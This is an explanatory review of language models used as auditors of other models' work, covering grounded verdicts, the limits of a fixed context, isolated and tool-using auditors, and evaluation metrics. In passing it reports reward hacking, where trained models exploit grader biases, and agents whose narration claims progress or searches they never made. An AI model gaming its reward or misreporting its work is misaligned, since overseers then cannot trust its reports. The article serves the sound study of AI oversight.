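# AI auditors that grade other models: grounded verdicts, the limits of a shared context, and isolated auditors with tools

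## What does an AI auditor do, and what is a grounded verdict?

An AI auditor is a language model that gives a verdict on another model's output or actions. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge", a "grader" or an "autograder". Its main attraction is cost, since expert human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic methods, which look for matching words or a fixed string, often fail when a correct answer is worded unexpectedly. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found several cases in which a language model with a single rubric graded open-ended answers at least as accurately as non-expert people, for less than a thousandth of the time and money.

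To run this kind of audit, a developer writes a prompt containing instructions and the work to be audited, such as an answer, a report, code, or a record of actions. The prompt often includes a grading aid, which may be a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference (an answer known to be correct). The auditor generates text in reply, and a program extracts the verdict from it. The verdict may be a score for one output, a preference between two outputs, or a pass or fail on one criterion. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested pass-or-fail auditors, which received a question and another model's answer and had to return a label such as "harmful" or "not_harmful" with an explanation.

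The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 and other models to grade chat assistants' answers. GPT-4's preferences agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

Auditors now do several jobs. Benchmark builders use them to grade answers to questions that have no reference answer, which *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan operations, describes as standard practice. Companies use them for monitoring. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end and sends suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Auditors also contribute to safety reviews, such as Anthropic's July 2026 alignment assessment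 of its model Claude Opus 5, which drew on an automated behavioural audit. Other auditors check citations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two benchmarks that do this. DeepResearch Bench scores the accuracy of a report's citations separately from the report's quality, and ReportBench compares the cited content with the sources.

In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number that reinforcement learning pushes the model to increase. OpenAI has used such graders on some of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). Errors matter more in training than in a benchmark because the model adapts to them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the auditor's score as the sum of three terms: the true quality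 of the response, a bias (such as higher scores for long answers) and random noise. Training raises the sum, and the increase can come from the bias as well as from better responses. The choice of auditor alone can change the result. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, under each of five auditors and got substantially different scores.

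### The fixed-context auditor

The simplest auditor works only from what someone hands it. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this fixed-context arrangement as

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the audited work, and C is the material that comes with it, such as a rubric, a reference answer, worked examples or part of a record. The auditor J turns the two into a verdict ŷ. As in statistics, the hat marks an estimate, because the auditor's verdict may differ from the correct verdict y.

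Definitions of "the auditor" differ. Biskupski and Kleber treat each pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate auditor, so the same model under a reworded instruction is a different J. They also count the grading criteria as part of the prompt, whereas You and colleagues put rubrics into C. The choice matters little as long as anyone comparing two auditors states which of the model, instructions and supplied material changed.

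J contains whatever the model learned in training. Anything else it knows about a particular case must come from its context, C, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. In a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to 10 maths questions, in both orders, making 20 judgements. With the default prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of them. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. Lack of ability does not explain the whole difference, since the same paper includes an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when given the problem alone but misjudged when also shown the wrong answers. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are no guide to current error rates, but they show that the same model, grading the same work, can return a different verdict because C has changed.

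### One claim, three questions

Take a research agent, a language model that searches for sources and writes a report on them. In a report on a new drug, the agent writes that a trial enrolled 312 patients, and it cites a paper. The enrolment figure in that paper is 213. Someone who wants this sentence checked may be asking any of these questions:

- Is the claim true?
- Does the cited source support it?
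- Did the agent read the source?

The easiest question to settle is whether the source supports the claim. It doesn't, because the report gives 312 and the paper gives 213, as anyone with both texts can confirm. The claim could still be true. The agent probably reversed the digits, but the paper could contain a misprint, or the trial could have kept recruiting after the paper came out. An auditor would need the trial's registry entry or a later publication to find out. Neither the report nor the paper shows whether the agent opened the paper. The agent may have miscopied the number from the paper, or it may have produced a number from its training data and added a plausible citation afterwards. The auditor can look for evidence of this in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results it received.

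*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a similar real case. A research agent wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC came to roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage was not in the source the agent cited, but came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the agent had received and did not cite. An auditor with only the report and the cited page would be right to mark the citation as insufficient, but wrong to conclude that the agent had made the figure up.

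An agent can also read a source without relying on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Its example is a model that already "knows" that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and the output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the page. In the paper's tests, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. An auditor cannot detect this from the finished text, and even a trajectory that shows the agent opening the page leaves some doubt about whether the agent used it. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a record of the original run, because language models vary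 from run to run even at settings meant to prevent it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) concludes that an audit has to rely on a record made at the time of the original run.

Answers and citations come apart in aggregate figures too. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 questions for which the supporting documents are known. The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, while its citations scored 71.55% against the known documents. So it often cited the right pages under a wrong answer. (The citation score compares document titles only. A report that cited the right paper for 312 patients would do well on it.)

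An auditor's "pass" therefore means little unless we know what question the auditor was answering. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for auditors of research agents, labels faults in the trajectory separately from faults in the final report, and the auditors it tested had limited success with both.

### Grounded verdicts

Suppose the auditor is checking whether the cited paper supports the enrolment figure. It could return "the citation appears inaccurate" or "unsupported: the report has 312 patients, the methods section of the cited paper has 213". Both verdicts are correct, but only the second is a grounded verdict, meaning that it rests on identified evidence that the auditor examined and another party can re-examine. A reader can confirm the second verdict in a minute by checking the paper's methods section.

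A grounded verdict can still be wrong. For example, the auditor has picked the wrong line if 213 is the number of patients who completed the trial and a table further down gives 312 as the number who enrolled. But a reader who follows the pointer to that line has a fair chance of noticing the mistake, whereas a bare verdict gives no line to check.

Grounding does not depend on tools. The auditor in MA-Bench fetches nothing, but it must cite the ground truth written into the rubric item in every verdict. An auditor could also run twenty searches and return only the word "fail", and its log would not show which page led to that verdict. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly says that research reports should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, and that a log of actions cannot replace those links.

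Developers also use "grounded" to describe the audited work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes groundedness checks, in which a grader verifies that the sources an agent retrieved support the claims in its report. An auditor can run that check and still give no grounds for its own verdict. The guide also recommends letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. That option is sensible for grounded verdicts too, because an auditor that must choose between pass and fail will return one of them even if its context holds no evidence on the point.

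### A fresh context and a set of tools

Developers often combine two popular but different ways to improve on a model that simply rereads its own work.

Suppose the research agent has finished its report and someone asks it, in the same conversation, to check the enrolment figure. Its context still holds everything that led to the error: the plan, the notes, the sentence with 312 in it. Isolation removes that material. An isolated auditor runs in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the audited work. Developers often get one by means of a subagent, a separate model session which another agent starts, with its own context and instructions, and which returns only a report. Tool access changes something else. A tool-using auditor can search, open files, run code or inspect a system before it decides, and so it can fetch the paper. The two choices give four arrangements:

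| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation as the research agent | The agent rereads its report and notes | The agent opens the paper again |
| Fresh context | A new session reads the report and whatever else someone supplies | A new session reads the report and fetches the paper |

Isolation removes text that might bias the auditor, such as a confident note that the figure is verified, but it adds no facts about the trial. An isolated auditor that receives only the report has nothing to check 312 against. Tools can retrieve the paper, which gives the figure as 213, but they don't remove bias from the earlier conversation. Isolation can also remove evidence, because the trajectory is part of that conversation. An isolated auditor can't tell whether the agent read the paper unless someone includes the trajectory in C.

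If a subagent with web search catches an error that the agent's self-check misses, the cause could be the fresh context, the search tool or the combination. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary either the context or the tool while holding the other fixed.

Published labels do not always help with this. Biskupski and Kleber tested a "second-level judge", a fresh call to the same model without tools, but that call received the original auditor's whole output, including its reasoning, so the text most likely to sway the judge was still in its context. You et al. define "Agent-as-a-Judge" broadly enough to include panels of models that reassess each other's reasoning without fetching anything from outside, so a result under that name may not involve tools. (They exclude systems that only repeat the same overall grading and take a vote.) When Anthropic advises an "isolated" judge for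 each dimension of a task, it means that each criterion should be graded separately.

### Measuring an auditor against known answers

To find out how good an auditor is, researchers give it work whose faults they already know. Suppose that 100 claims from research reports include 20 faulty ones, like the enrolment figure, and that an auditor flags 24 of the 100. The numbers here are invented:

| | Auditor flags | Auditor passes | Total |
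|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 4 faulty claims the auditor passed are misses, and the 8 sound claims it flagged are false alarms. Recall is the share of faulty claims the auditor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an auditor needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

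These figures depend on which outcome counts as a hit. Some studies treat "supported" as the outcome to detect instead of "faulty". On the same 100 verdicts, precision then becomes 72 of 76, recall becomes 72 of 80, and F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.92. Precision also depends on how many claims are faulty. If only 2 claims in 100 were faulty, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, about 14% of the flags would be right.

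Recall alone is easy to misread, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. He inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave an auditor with 14 billion parameters only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault, its recall was between 34% and 76%. None of these faults had changed the reply, so the auditor saw the same text as in the clean runs and could not have detected them. Its recall equaled its flag rate on the clean runs. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on faulty ones, which leaves zero here. A similar subtraction in the table takes the 10% false-alarm rate (8 of 80 sound claims) from the 80% recall, leaving 70 percentage points.

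Some auditors return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, so the researcher must choose a threshold for flagging claims. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The auditor in the table has only two scores, flag and pass, and its AUROC is 0.85.

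Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, the auditor matches the known labels on 88 of 100 claims, but an auditor that passed everything would match on 80. The auditor flags 24% of claims, and 20% are faulty. If flags and faults were unrelated, 4.8% of claims would be both flagged and faulty (0.24 × 0.20) and 60.8% would be both passed and sound (0.76 × 0.80), for an expected agreement of 65.6%. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. The auditor that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. The 80% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported is a raw rate, without this correction.

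Biskupski and Kleber use Fleiss' kappa, a relative of kappa that handles more than two sets of ratings, to compare an auditor's verdicts over repeated runs. A high value shows that the auditor is consistent, but a consistent auditor could make the same mistake every time. To measure correctness, they compare the verdicts with human labels. A single person labelled all 534 entries, and an auditor that disagrees with a label counts as wrong even when the label is mistaken.

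## What can an auditor establish from its own context alone?

Some of an auditor's mistakes come from weak reasoning, and a better model would avoid them. Others happen because the auditor's context lacks the fact that decides the case. Better reasoning can't fix those, because in the fixed-context formula, ŷ = J(x, C), the verdict ŷ depends only on x and the context C.

Suppose the research agent reports 312 patients, which is a copying error in one case and matches the source paper in another. The report is the same in both cases, so an auditor that receives only the report and a rubric is equally likely to flag the sentence in each. A new prompt can raise or lower that likelihood, but it can't help the auditor tell the two cases apart.

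The one exception is when the model's training data contained the paper, because the model may have learned the right number. But it has to know the number reliably, since a vague memory of a trial with a few hundred patients fits both 312 and 213.

In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so an auditor that saw only the reply would get the same input from a faulty run as from a clean one. When he told the same 14-billion-parameter model to check each step of the run, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs, though with 100 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. A scripted support desk is much simpler than real work, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the model would do in other settings. But the model could recognise these faults once it examined the steps that contained them.

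When the deciding fact is missing, the auditor can only judge plausibility, or how well a claim fits the rest of the text and what the model learned in training. Even with no source, it would rightly flag a trial with 312 million patients, and it could score respectably on a mixed set of claims, where the false ones tend to be odd. But it can't detect errors that leave a claim just as plausible, such as swapping 213 for 312. You et al. warn of the opposite error, in which an auditor without outside evidence may penalise a valid approach that is new to it.

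### Facts about the world and the state of a system

The missing fact may be about the world, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information, or about the state of a particular system, such as the contents of a file, the records in a database or the result of running some code. You et al. treat both as the same limit, since in both cases x and C lack evidence that the verdict needs. For example, a coding agent may report that it fixed a bug and saved the change. Its report may look complete even though the file is unchanged, perhaps because the agent saved its work in the wrong folder.

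A newer or larger model may have learned more facts about the world, and so may need less help with them. But no training data can contain the state of a file that an agent edited this morning. Either the auditor has to inspect the file, or someone else has to inspect it and put the result in C. A copy of the file from before the agent's last command may already be out of date.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) reports a case from a simulated company of 72 people. The program that generated the company's messages, tickets and pages also recorded the correct answers. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared in the document system on a certain day. It answered that no such page existed and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant one. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it.

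Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two other models, without a reference answer or a record of the search. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking all of that day's activity in the document system, which it could not confirm. Flynt's own program compares the agent's answer with the known answer, and the agent's searches with a list of places it should have looked. The program gave the answer 0 and the whole run 0.191.

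The comparison was uneven, because Flynt's program had the answer key and the search log and the two auditors had neither. It is also a single case, reported by the program's developer. Flynt calls this kind of failure common, but he gives auditors' scores for only one of his 96 questions, so we can't tell from the paper how often auditors pass such answers. The case does show that two recent models can give high marks to a fluent account of an inadequate search. A list of the pages created that day would have given either auditor the fact it lacked.

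This problem especially affects claims that something does not exist, because "no page was created" reads the same whether the agent searched thoroughly or not at all. Even a correct "no" is weak evidence that the agent looked. When Flynt gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro only the questions about absence, without the documents, it scored 0.487, which he describes as close to chance, and with search tools it scored 0.359. His program therefore gives most of the marks on these questions for searching the right places and only 30% for the answer.

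Auditors that read an agent's own narration can credit the agent with progress it did not make, as *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found with a GPT-4o auditor.

### Four levels of access to a source

Someone who wants an auditor to check the enrolment figure can give it more or less of the cited paper. What the auditor can mean by "supported" depends on how much it gets:

| The auditor receives | "Supported" can mean |
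|---|---|
| The report alone | The claim is plausible and fits the rest of the report |
| The agent's summary of the paper | The claim matches what the agent wrote about the paper |
| A passage the agent chose | The claim follows from that passage |
| The whole paper | The claim follows from the paper, and nothing else in the paper contradicts it |

With the report alone, the auditor can compare one sentence with another. If the report states that the trial had two groups, of 107 and 106 patients, a total other than 213 is a contradiction. The auditor can flag it without any source, although it can't tell which of the figures is wrong. If the report never gives the group sizes, the auditor can only judge whether the total is plausible.

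The agent wrote both the summary and the report, so agreement between them shows that the agent was consistent, not that the claim is true or even that the paper supports it. If the agent misread 213 as 312 while summarizing the paper, 312 will appear in both texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 claims in a set of reports are faulty, and that the agent made 15 of the errors while reading the papers and 5 while copying from its summaries. An auditor that compares the reports with the summaries can find at most 5 of the 20, however capable it is. Disagreement is more useful, because at least one of the two texts must then be wrong.

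A passage from the paper contains the source's own words, so the auditor can use it to catch a misreading. Suppose the agent reports that a trial enrolled 312 patients. If it attaches the sentence "213 patients were enrolled", the error is obvious. But the agent picks the passage. If the paper says that 312 people were screened and 213 of them joined the trial, an agent that confused the two groups will probably attach a sentence about the 312. An auditor that sees only "the initial population comprised 312 adults" may well accept the claim. The auditor also has to assume that the passage is genuine, unless a separate program copied it from the paper.

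*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) gives a small example of an auditor working from passages. GPT-5.4 graded answers from an assistant that helps students with policy questions, and it received the passages the assistant had retrieved. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. Its agreement with human raters, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only moderate on groundedness, at 0.400, and lower on correctness, at 0.144. It was also more generous than the humans on correctness, averaging 1.44 against their 1.24, while the groundedness averages were almost equal. These results would be expected if the passages were enough to establish whether they supported an answer but not always enough to establish whether it was right. The paper offers another explanation, that language models tend to be lenient on accuracy. One run of one small assistant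 isn't enough evidence to choose between the two.

With the whole paper, the auditor no longer depends on the passage the agent chose. It can find in the methods section that 312 people were screened and 213 enrolled, and flag the claim. Auditors still make mistakes even when they have the evidence they need. Whether the claim is true is also a separate question from whether the agent read the paper.

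### Political claims with and without evidence

DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much models' verdicts depend on the evidence they receive. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to reproduce ratings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact rates claims as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire", which means both false and ridiculous. The models could also answer "not enough information". The main comparison used the same 6,137 claims for every model.

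In the basic condition, a model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. Four of the models could also use their providers' web search. In the curated condition, each model received summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database that covered almost the whole archive. A retrieval program chose the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. When it chose six, they included the summary of the article about that claim 98% of the time.

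DeVerna and colleagues scored the results by macro F1, which is the F1 for each of the six labels, averaged with equal weight:

| Evidence | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| No search, 13 models | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| Web search, GPT-4o Search | 0.76 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 |
| Web search, two Gemini 2.0 models | 0.25 and 0.27 |
| Six curated summaries, with or without search | 0.38 to 0.92 |

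Without evidence, extra reasoning made little difference. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the best F1 score in this condition, 0.38, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o. The reasoning models that beat their ordinary counterparts did so by an average of 0.06, and one Gemini reasoning model did slightly worse than its counterpart. Curated summaries raised F1 by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o rose from 0.26 to 0.90. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached only 0.38 with the same six summaries, so a weak model won't necessarily use the evidence well.

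An auditor with a search tool can still reach a verdict without finding the fact that settles the case. GPT-4o Search scored 0.50 higher than GPT-4o, and it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The two Gemini models scored slightly lower with search on than off. One included a web link in only 14 of its answers and the other in none, which suggests that their searches seldom supplied anything they could use.

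Each summary in the curated condition ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the label, without weighing any evidence. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by access to the right information, not by their reasoning about it. Their figures support the claim about access, but the experiment doesn't establish the claim about reasoning, because the models never had to work out a rating from the evidence with PolitiFact's verdict removed. The curated condition is best read as a test of whether a model can use a reliable third party's conclusion.

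The low scores without evidence also need careful interpretation, because they measure agreement with PolitiFact's labels, and the line between "false" and "pants on fire" is partly subjective. DeVerna and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate after the researchers merged the labels into true and false. Some of the failures must therefore be disagreements about degree. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have been trained on more of the claims.

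### Guessing when the evidence is missing

An auditor that lacks the deciding fact could report that it can't decide, but the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested seldom did. In about 3% of cases the retrieval program failed to find the matching article, and "not enough information" would often have been the sensible answer. The models usually picked one of PolitiFact's labels anyway, and when they did abstain, the matching article had often been retrieved. The researchers point out that no one knows for certain when a model should abstain, because a model without the matching article might still know the answer from training or from a related summary. Some of the verdicts given without the article may therefore have been justified.

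An earlier experiment found similar behaviour when searches returned nothing. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts with errors in them, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 697 claims by hand and asked GPT-4o to check them. Without search results, it gave no assessment of 45% of the claims. With search results, that share fell to 16%. Correct assessments with error-free reasoning rose from 49% to 69%, and wrong assessments rose from 4.7% to 13%.

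The search engine returned nothing for 114 of the claims. GPT-4o declined to judge 40 of them and gave a verdict on the other 74. It was right on 64 and wrong on 10, though its reasoning was faulty in 6 of the 64. An auditor that guessed "false" whenever it found nothing would usually be right, because about three-quarters of all the claims in the study were false. Yao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did this. Their prompt introduced a list of search results, and the model may have treated an empty list as a sign that the claim was false. The same habit would produce false alarms on true but obscure claims.

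A correct verdict, then, can come from the supplied evidence, from training or from a lucky guess, and the label alone doesn't show which. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) proposes a way to find out. The auditor receives a claim and a set of evidence S, and returns a label together with the pieces of evidence it relied on, E⁽⁰⁾. The researcher deletes those pieces, which leaves

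S¹ = S \ E⁽⁰⁾

and asks about the same claim again. The auditor names its evidence once more, the researcher deletes that as well, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. One unchanged label after a deletion proves little, because the remaining evidence may support the same verdict. If the label stays the same after everything relevant has gone, the auditor can't be getting it from the supplied material.

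### What the text alone can decide

An auditor with a fixed context can still judge many criteria, because they concern only the text. It needs no outside source to determine whether a report has the required sections, whether its tone is polite, whether it answers the question or whether two of its figures contradict each other. Giving the auditor a search tool for these checks adds cost without supplying any evidence the verdict needs. You et al., who survey auditors that gather their own evidence, accept that a fixed context still suits open-ended answers from a model. It works less well for agents' actions and specialist reports, where the claims depend on outside facts.

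An auditor can also check a factual answer if its context includes a reference answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an auditor graded short factual answers with the correct answers in its prompt. It agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer, and on 99.3% of answers to questions with several. The task was close to matching one text against another, which helps explain the high agreement.

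Legal answers are harder to match. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that an auditor model agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. Most of the disagreements were false alarms. The auditor failed 15% of the answers that humans considered correct, often because they were accurate but incomplete, and passed only about 3% of those that humans considered wrong. A developer mainly worried about missed errors could accept that. The false alarms would be a bigger problem if the verdicts were used as training rewards, because the model being trained would lose reward for sound answers.

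*AgentJudgeBench*, a 2026 test of auditors that grade agents' use of tools, found that without the correct answer, auditors of every size levelled off at 77–82% accuracy on hard queries. Missing facts may partly explain this shared ceiling, but they can't fully explain it, because giving the auditors the correct answer sometimes made their verdicts worse. Structured rubrics improved the results by up to 6.5 points.

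Rubric items often mix things the auditor can read with things it can't. For example, "The report cites its sources correctly" could refer to the format of the citations, which is visible in the report, or to whether the sources support the claims, which the auditor can't check without the sources. If a developer splits the item in two, a fixed-context auditor can still grade the format.

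## How well do auditors check a claim when the source is in front of them?

Giving an auditor the source prevents errors caused by missing facts. The auditor can still make mistakes in identifying the claim, finding the relevant passage, or comparing the two.

### Checking one claim at a time

Usually, a program or a model splits the report into single claims and matches each one with the passage or page the report cites for it. The auditor then reads the claim alongside the source and decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it.

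Splitting can produce claims that are too big or too small. "The trial enrolled 312 patients and cut hospital stays by two days" contains two claims, and a single verdict can't show that only the first is false. If the splitter shortens "among patients over 65, the drug cut hospital stays" to "the drug cut hospital stays", the auditor checks a broader claim than the report made and may flag a sound sentence.

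Matching claims to sources is hard when citations are grouped together. *Time to REFLECT*, the benchmark for auditors of research agents, reprints part of a report on video-editing software that gives market shares for three products and then lists five citations. A reader can't tell which page should supply which figure. An auditor that tests every figure against every page will raise false alarms, since a page about one product needn't mention the others, while one that accepts any single match will overlook citations that add nothing. A link can also load but lead to the wrong text, such as a login page.

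In the last step, the auditor may overlook a small difference in wording, or rely on what it learned in training instead of on the source. It may also confuse a source that contradicts the claim with one that does not settle it. This matters because the repairs differ. If the cited paper reports 213 patients and the claim gives a different number, the writer should correct the number, but if the paper gives no enrolment figure, the writer needs another source.

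### Citations with the page supplied

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this procedure with eight models as auditors in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They generated overviews of 25 topics, including calculus and beekeeping, with a source for each claim. They then introduced errors into about 60% of the claims. The 19 kinds of error included a wrong date, a reversal of cause and effect, and a link to a real page on another topic. A program extracted 624 claims, each paired with its cited page. The auditor received the claim and the text of the page, and judged in separate calls whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. "Not supported" covered both claims that the page contradicted and claims that it did not settle.

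One edited claim, for example, cites an online textbook and describes the Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, as a finite sum of terms. The cited page covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines them as infinite sums and so doesn't support the claim.

To produce the correct labels, six models graded every pair, and a human reviewer then checked all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. By these labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. About 40% of the claims were unedited, so many of those must have lacked support too.

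| Auditor | Relative cost | Relevance, F1 | Relevance, kappa | Support, F1 | Support, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
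| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

The most expensive auditor cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals of all eight auditors' F1 scores on support overlap. This doesn't show that the eight are equally good, because only about 115 of the pairs were supported. The intervals are therefore wide (0.68 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6), and the test could easily miss a moderate difference. It also didn't include any very small models. Still, the results give a developer little reason to pay for the largest model to check citations when the page is already in the prompt.

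The F1 scores overstate how well the auditors judged relevance. F1 treats a pass as the outcome to detect, so an auditor that passed every page would score 0.88, higher than six of the eight auditors did. Its kappa would be 0, which makes kappa the better guide for relevance. The instructions caused some of the trouble. The test for relevance was whether the page provided supporting information, which overlaps with the second question, and the labelling models disagreed most often about pages on the right topic with the wrong facts. All eight auditors were stricter than the labels, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages.

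Auditors with similar scores made opposite errors when judging whether a source supports a claim. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have nearly the same F1 and kappa, but the published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini passed about 71 unsupported claims and flagged about 21 supported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B passed about 12 unsupported claims and flagged about 54 supported ones, or 47% of all the supported claims. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main failure in judging support is excessive strictness, because the auditors caught at least about 86% of even the subtlest edits. That holds for most of the eight auditors, but three passed more claims than were labeled as supported, so their misses outnumbered their false alarms. If these verdicts were used as training rewards, a model could learn to cite less from a strict auditor or to give bad citations from a lenient one.

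GPT-5-mini, which came first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came first on support, were also among the six models that helped produce the labels. On the 378 disputed decisions, which the human settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance with an F1 of 0.832, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. All of these results come from one long document with one pair of prompts.

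### Faults that nobody points out

The auditors in that test knew which claim to check and which page to check it against. In a harder test, *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) examined whether auditors give a lower score to work with a single fault when they aren't told what or where the fault is.

A language model rewrote one step or passage in trajectories and reports from existing research agents to introduce a chosen fault. The edit had to be small and plausible and leave everything else unchanged. One edit replaced "selenate" with "selenite", a different compound, in a report on crops. Another swapped two citation numbers. Automatic filters removed bad edits, and two people with graduate-level training then confirmed that the fault was present in the new version, absent from the original, and not accompanied by other serious faults. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. Any other errors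 in the original were also in the edited version.

This produced 472 pairs in three groups:

- 140 pairs had a fault in the agent's reasoning, such as made-up evidence, ignored evidence or a search that went round in circles.
- 132 had a fault in its use of tools, such as a wrong value in a search or a claim pinned on the wrong source.
- 200 had a fault in the final report, ranging from fabrication and bad citations to poor grammar.

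Fourteen models served as auditors. In the main test, an auditor scored each version separately, without seeing the other. It succeeded only if

S(original) > S(faulty)

where S is its score, averaged over several criteria. The best results were 45.7% on reasoning, by GPT-OSS-120B, and 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports, both by GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3%, 53.0% and 35.0%. Small gaps between models mean little here, since GPT-5.3-Codex beat Claude Opus 4.7 on tool use by only two pairs out of 132.

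Equal scores count as a failure in these percentages, so 50% is not the chance level. An auditor that gave every text 4 out of 5 would score 0%. An auditor that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would tie 10% of the time and rate the original higher in half of the remaining cases, for a score of 45%. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% on reasoning. It is unlikely to have preferred the faulty version in all 140 pairs, so it must have given most pairs identical scores. The published tables don't separate ties from wrong preferences, so an auditor at 45.7% may have ranked most pairs correctly when it gave the two texts different scores, or it may have been guessing.

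A low score still matters in practice, because a developer who filters reports by the auditor's marks gains nothing if the auditor gives the sound and the faulty version the same mark.

Trajectories in this benchmark include what each tool returned, so an auditor that read a whole trajectory could compare the agent's claims with the material the agent had retrieved. The paper includes the prompts for trajectories but none for reports, and it doesn't state whether auditors of reports saw the cited pages. Without those pages, an auditor could catch the selenite error only by using what it had learned in training. The 47.5% on reports therefore doesn't measure how well auditors compare a claim with its source, though the results on reasoning and tool use come closer to doing so.

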